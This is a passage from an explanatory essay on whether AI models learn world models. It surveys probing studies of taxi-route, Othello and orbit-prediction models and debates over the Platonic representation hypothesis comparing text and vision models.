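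The table shows that the rescue doesn't extend to the other two models. The detour column gives the share of valid routes when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Score on the stricter test (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes with detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
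|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Othello shows the same pattern. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, the Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. This matters for language because people write with a purpose, more like champions than random players. The random datasets were also larger, so quantity may account for some of the difference. But the model trained on varied shortest routes saw about ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and its map was hardly better.

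### Kepler or Newton

Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a model to predict the next position, which it did almost perfectly.

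The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the program worked from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the right law.

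In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

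Liu and colleagues instead gave their models plain numbers, in a simpler simulation of one planet orbiting a fixed sun. A model given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while a model given only the last two represented the force better than the shape. The model with the longer history made better predictions.

That complicates Sutskever's argument, because the better predictor represented the orbit's shape, not the force that produces it. The model had still learned that the planet's path is an ellipse, which is more than learning which numbers tend to follow which. But training a model to predict well may lead it to a good summary of the effects rather than the deepest explanation.

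### What a probe can show

Liu and colleagues' evidence comes only from probes. They didn't edit the represented force to see whether the predictions changed, so their models may represent the force without using it to make predictions. They also point out that a probe requires researchers to know in advance what to look for. More generally, researchers may find their own concepts in the numbers because those are the only concepts they test.

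Othello-GPT illustrates the problem. Simple probes for "black" and "white" suggested that the model had no simple representation of the board, but it had one in terms of "mine" and "yours". The worry is less serious where researchers have also edited the model. If people had only imposed these labels, it would be hard to explain why changing "mine" to "yours" inside the model produces the right moves, even for a board that no legal game could reach. A successful edit shows that the model uses this representation, but the model may also use others.

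In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues used a different test, based on what a model learns next. They gave Othello models small sets of boards with arbitrary yes-or-no labels, then checked whether the models gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. A GPT-style model trained on Othello did so 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one without that training. When they trained models to report the whole board, the incorrect boards the models reported often had the same legal moves as the correct ones. The models seemed to have kept enough information about the board to choose a legal move, but not always more.

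Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, which stores corners with the same legal turns close together. But the model could still distinguish individual corners. They think the grouping even helps, since confusing two such corners doesn't immediately cause an illegal turn.

### From games to ordinary text

Benjamin Spiegel, in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), objects that Othello is too unlike the physical world to support this argument. The moves completely determine the state of the board, and two people can play the whole game with pen and paper. Nobody can sweep a floor or drive a car that way, and Spiegel sees no reason to think that a description in words determines the state of the physical world.

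Spiegel also doubts that language models need a world model to sound as if they have one. People know that "The fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A model could instead learn a rule about which nouns can go on either side of "is in". It would need an enormous number of such rules, but it has plenty of text to learn them from. He cites a report that Othello-GPT itself relies on rules of thumb, some of which fail in certain games. The editing experiments are the best evidence against his view of Othello, but they don't address his point that the physical world is different.

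The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is thinner. Sutskever mentions an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Li and colleagues cite Mostafa Abdou and others, who found in 2021 that BERT's internal representations of colours partly match the geometry of a standard colour space. Beckmann and colleagues cite more recent work on spatial language, including a 2025 paper by Matthieu Tehenan and others that reports simple spatial world models in large language models.

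These results concern a few properties at a time, and a 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues shows how uneven such knowledge can be. They gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats, and it solved every puzzle whose clues determined who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 on the stricter test also used for the taxi models. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that a model can solve all the ordinary puzzles and still have this problem.

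Sutskever thinks vision would teach a model some things that text doesn't capture, and teach it others much faster. A text-only model can still learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about colour slowly gets into what people write. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, while a model can train on trillions. Sutskever describes the difference between text and images as an exchange rate. Spiegel gives sweeping and driving as examples where he thinks no amount of text would be enough.

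## Whether text and images lead models to the same picture of the world

If text and images both carry information about the same world, a model trained only on text and a model trained only on pictures might come to represent that world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening. They describe a photograph (X) and a sentence (Y) as two projections of the real world (Z). They argue that a model trained on either has to represent more about Z as it gets better at its tasks, so better models should become more alike. They call the endpoint of this convergence the platonic representation.

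The Platonic representation hypothesis is that all good models represent things in the same way, and that this shared representation is a statistical model of reality. Earlier researchers called the first idea the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. Most of the experiments test only whether the models' representations are alike.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers compare two models by looking at which items each model places close together. Comparing their representations number by number wouldn't work, because the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

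The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much a vision model and a language model agree on which items are similar. For example, one of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia might show a lighthouse. The vision model's representations give the 10 pictures closest to it, and the language model's give the 10 captions closest to its caption. If 3 of those captions belong to pictures among the 10, the lighthouse scores 3/10, or 0.3. In general, an item's score is |A ∩ B| / k, where A and B are the two sets of neighbours and k is the number in each. The models' overall score is the average over all the items. Models with identical neighbours would score 1, and neighbours picked at random would give about 10/1,024, or 0.01.

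Huh and colleagues ran this test on a range of language and vision models. The better a language model predicted web text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. But the score reached only 0.16, which is fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. They left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks were more similar to each other than those that did badly.

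They expect this trend because few representations work well for many tasks at once, so every added task rules out some alternatives. Bigger models are also more likely to find the best solution, if there is one, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the data equally well.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that certain models would converge in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. It does best if the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* equals log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))], give or take a constant, where P(a,b) is the probability of finding them together. If dogs and leads turn up together eight times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is ln 8, or about 2.1. Suppose also that every event in the world produces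 exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. Pictures of dogs and leads then occur together exactly as often as sentences about them, so a vision model and a language model would both learn this value.

Real pictures and captions don't match like this. Huh and colleagues accept that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two models' data share limits how similar the models can be. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the score, as this would predict.

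The hypothesis also suggests how much years of listening would help the octopus once it saw a coconut, a question the octopus story left open. Huh and colleagues compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether someone born blind could, on gaining sight, tell shapes apart by looking. They expect that the person couldn't at first but soon could, after some visual experience let them match sights to shapes they already knew by touch. They cite evidence that blind children who gained sight learned to do this quickly. A text-only model would similarly have a head start in learning from pictures.

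### Fifteen million pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. On the original 1,024 pictures, the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135. When the researchers looked for neighbours among 15 million captioned pictures, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above the score expected by chance, which also fell, to less than one in a million. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the size of the set alone doesn't explain the drop.

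In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles, and both models pick them because nothing closer is available. In a set of millions, the vision model finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. Most of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove.

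The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the set so that it always contained 1% of the items, or 10 neighbours out of 1,024 and 150,000 out of 15 million. This shows that text and images lead models to similar broad categories, and that the 2024 result wasn't an accident of a small sample. The drop with 10 neighbours shows that the models' representations still differ, because identical representations would give the same neighbours at every scale.

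Koepke and colleagues tested whether language and vision models differ partly because short captions leave out most of what a picture shows. They generated descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer descriptions made the language and vision models more similar, but the similarity stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words and remained well below that between two vision models.

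The text and image models differ in their overall arrangement of the pictures as well as in fine detail. When the researchers ranked the distances between pictures of the same category, the similarity between text and image models was 77–85% of that between vision models. For the average positions of the categories, it was about 84%. It was lowest, at 51–58%, when they ranked all the pictures together.

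Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, and his co-authors think text and images lead models to the same representation. Koepke and colleagues note that some people take this as a reason to train on text alone, and cite Isola's point that it is just as good a reason to train on images alone. Alexei Efros, who worked on the retest, disagrees with Isola. He and his co-authors think each kind of data leads to its own representation, and point out that people visit art museums and don't just read the catalogue. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world as a particular animal perceives it, which is made of heat for a tick and echoes for a bat.

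### Corrections and cleaner captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measures comparing the whole layout of two sets of representations give higher scores to models whose representations contain more numbers, even when the numbers are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance.

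To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and recorded the scores that arose by chance. They set a threshold, τ, that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. A raw score *s* above the threshold becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything below it becomes zero. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

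The correction cut the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of the whole layout, but left it near 0.85 for the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The models became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

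Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on close neighbours collapses, but they looked at much smaller neighbourhoods than Gröger and colleagues did. Gröger and colleagues counted 10 neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, as local. Koepke and colleagues call that scale coarse, and they also found agreement there.

A more genuine disagreement is over whether better language models are still becoming more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original pictures. Recent models that did better on reasoning and general knowledge did not continue the 2024 trend, although it partly held for two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. In November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues traced the weak trend to Wikipedia's short and noisy captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between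 similarity and results on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

On two sets of better captions, the nearest-neighbour score itself rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models trained on the same kind of data. But Herbst and colleagues also mainly used 10 neighbours out of 1,024. Their results are good evidence that broad similarity still increases as models become more capable, but they don't explain the drop at 15 million pictures.

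### Carrying a word from one model to another

Shared neighbours don't show that models use their representations in similar ways. Interventions can test this more directly, as they did with Othello-GPT. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the change to a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that would convert one model's changes into another's, fitting it on 1,446 words and testing it on words they had left out.

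In one example, researchers took the change that turns "dog" into "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. They rotated it and added it to the internal numbers that represent a photograph of a dog in Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal as an elephant. Changes taken from text-only models worked in 91% of tests, compared with 99% for changes taken from Qwen3-VL itself. When a picture showed two dogs side by side, the researchers could usually change the answer for one dog without changing it for the other.

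However, Qwen3-VL's developers had already trained it to connect pictures with words, using images paired with text. Simple word statistics also explain part of the result, since a rotation based on GloVe, an older method that uses only how often words occur together, worked 51% of the time.

Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with image classifiers trained without any text. Changes taken from language models pushed the classifiers towards the right category, but only 23% as strongly as changes taken from the classifiers themselves, and about two-thirds of the effect also went to related categories. These classifiers had still learned from 1,000 categories that people had chosen. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which learn from pictures without labels, showed no such agreement with language models. Many of the neighbour results used these same vision models, so sharing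 neighbours with a language model evidently doesn't guarantee that a word's direction will transfer to the vision model.

### Levine's explanation

Human choices shaped all these experiments, so there may be a different explanation for what the models have in common. Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley who co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, offered one in June 2025. He began with an argument he thinks may be wrong. Scientists tend to trust a theory that explains a lot with a simple rule, as Hooke's law does for springs. Language models acquire many abilities of the human mind through a simple training method, so perhaps the mind acquires them in a similar way.

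Levine suggests instead that language models get these abilities by copying people, who had already learned about the world by some other method. Training on text would then be "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". He says this also explains why models that learn to predict video had not matched the success of language models. A model trained on video has to work out for itself how to represent the physical world, whereas text already contains the results of people doing that.

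*Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, a 2026 paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, describes models as still struggling with general problem-solving in vision and explores training on video as a remedy. Progress in robotics is uneven. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, reports that Nvidia researchers have built software that lets physical robots run their own experiments, though he calls the process crude. A robot model described in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* still does many of its tasks in places where little else moves.

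All this fits Levine's explanation, but there are others. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, points to how little data robots have to learn from. That can't explain the trouble with video, which is plentiful. A blog post, *Some thoughts on the platonic representation*, suggests that text is mostly useful information because people write to communicate, while most pixels in a video are noise or much like the ones around them. If this is why models have trouble with video, more computing power or better methods might make up for it.

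Levine expects robots to catch up. In 2025, his median estimate for when robots would run households on their own was 2030, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026) reports him as arguing that the next phase depends on collecting the right real-world data. This is consistent with his essay, since a robot that can't copy a skill from text has to learn it from experience. But it also means slow progress in robotics can't show whether Levine or Goldberg is right.

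Othello-GPT is better evidence against a strong version of Levine's view. It learned the state of the board from random moves, with no player's thinking to copy, so next-token prediction can recover something other than a human mind. People's thoughts shape all ordinary text, however, so a language model trained on it could learn about people and the world at once. Levine's explanation is most plausible for abilities such as reasoning, which is far clearer in text than in video.

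His reading also gives a role to the people who carry the objects in Plato's story, whom the picture of two projections leaves out. People have a similar role in the Wikipedia test, because they took most of the photographs, chose them for articles and wrote the captions.

### Similar models and true ones

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth. A standard worry about such views is that agreement can have other causes. Astronomers agreed for more than a thousand years that the sun goes round the earth, partly because they saw the same sky and read the same books. Models also share influences. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make systems resemble people, and that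 the available hardware suits some designs better than others.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs gives roughly the same arrangement that language models learn from text. Both also resemble a standard colour space designed to match human perception. But the physical spectrum is a line with red at one end and violet at the other, and people see the two ends as similar. Cameras, too, record colour in a way that suits human eyes. The photographs and the text may therefore have led to the same arrangement because both reflect human vision.

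The proof about the idealised world doesn't remove the worry, because it assumes that each picture and each sentence captures an event completely. Anything the two models learn about their data is then automatically true of the events. Huh and colleagues add in a footnote that an "event" could be just a label that links observations, with no physical meaning, and that this may be closer to what Plato intended. "Reality" would then mean little more than the pattern common to the data, and it would be much easier to show that models converge on it.

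Differences between models aren't evidence of error. If a vision model groups cars by pose and a language model groups them by make, both groupings capture something true about cars.
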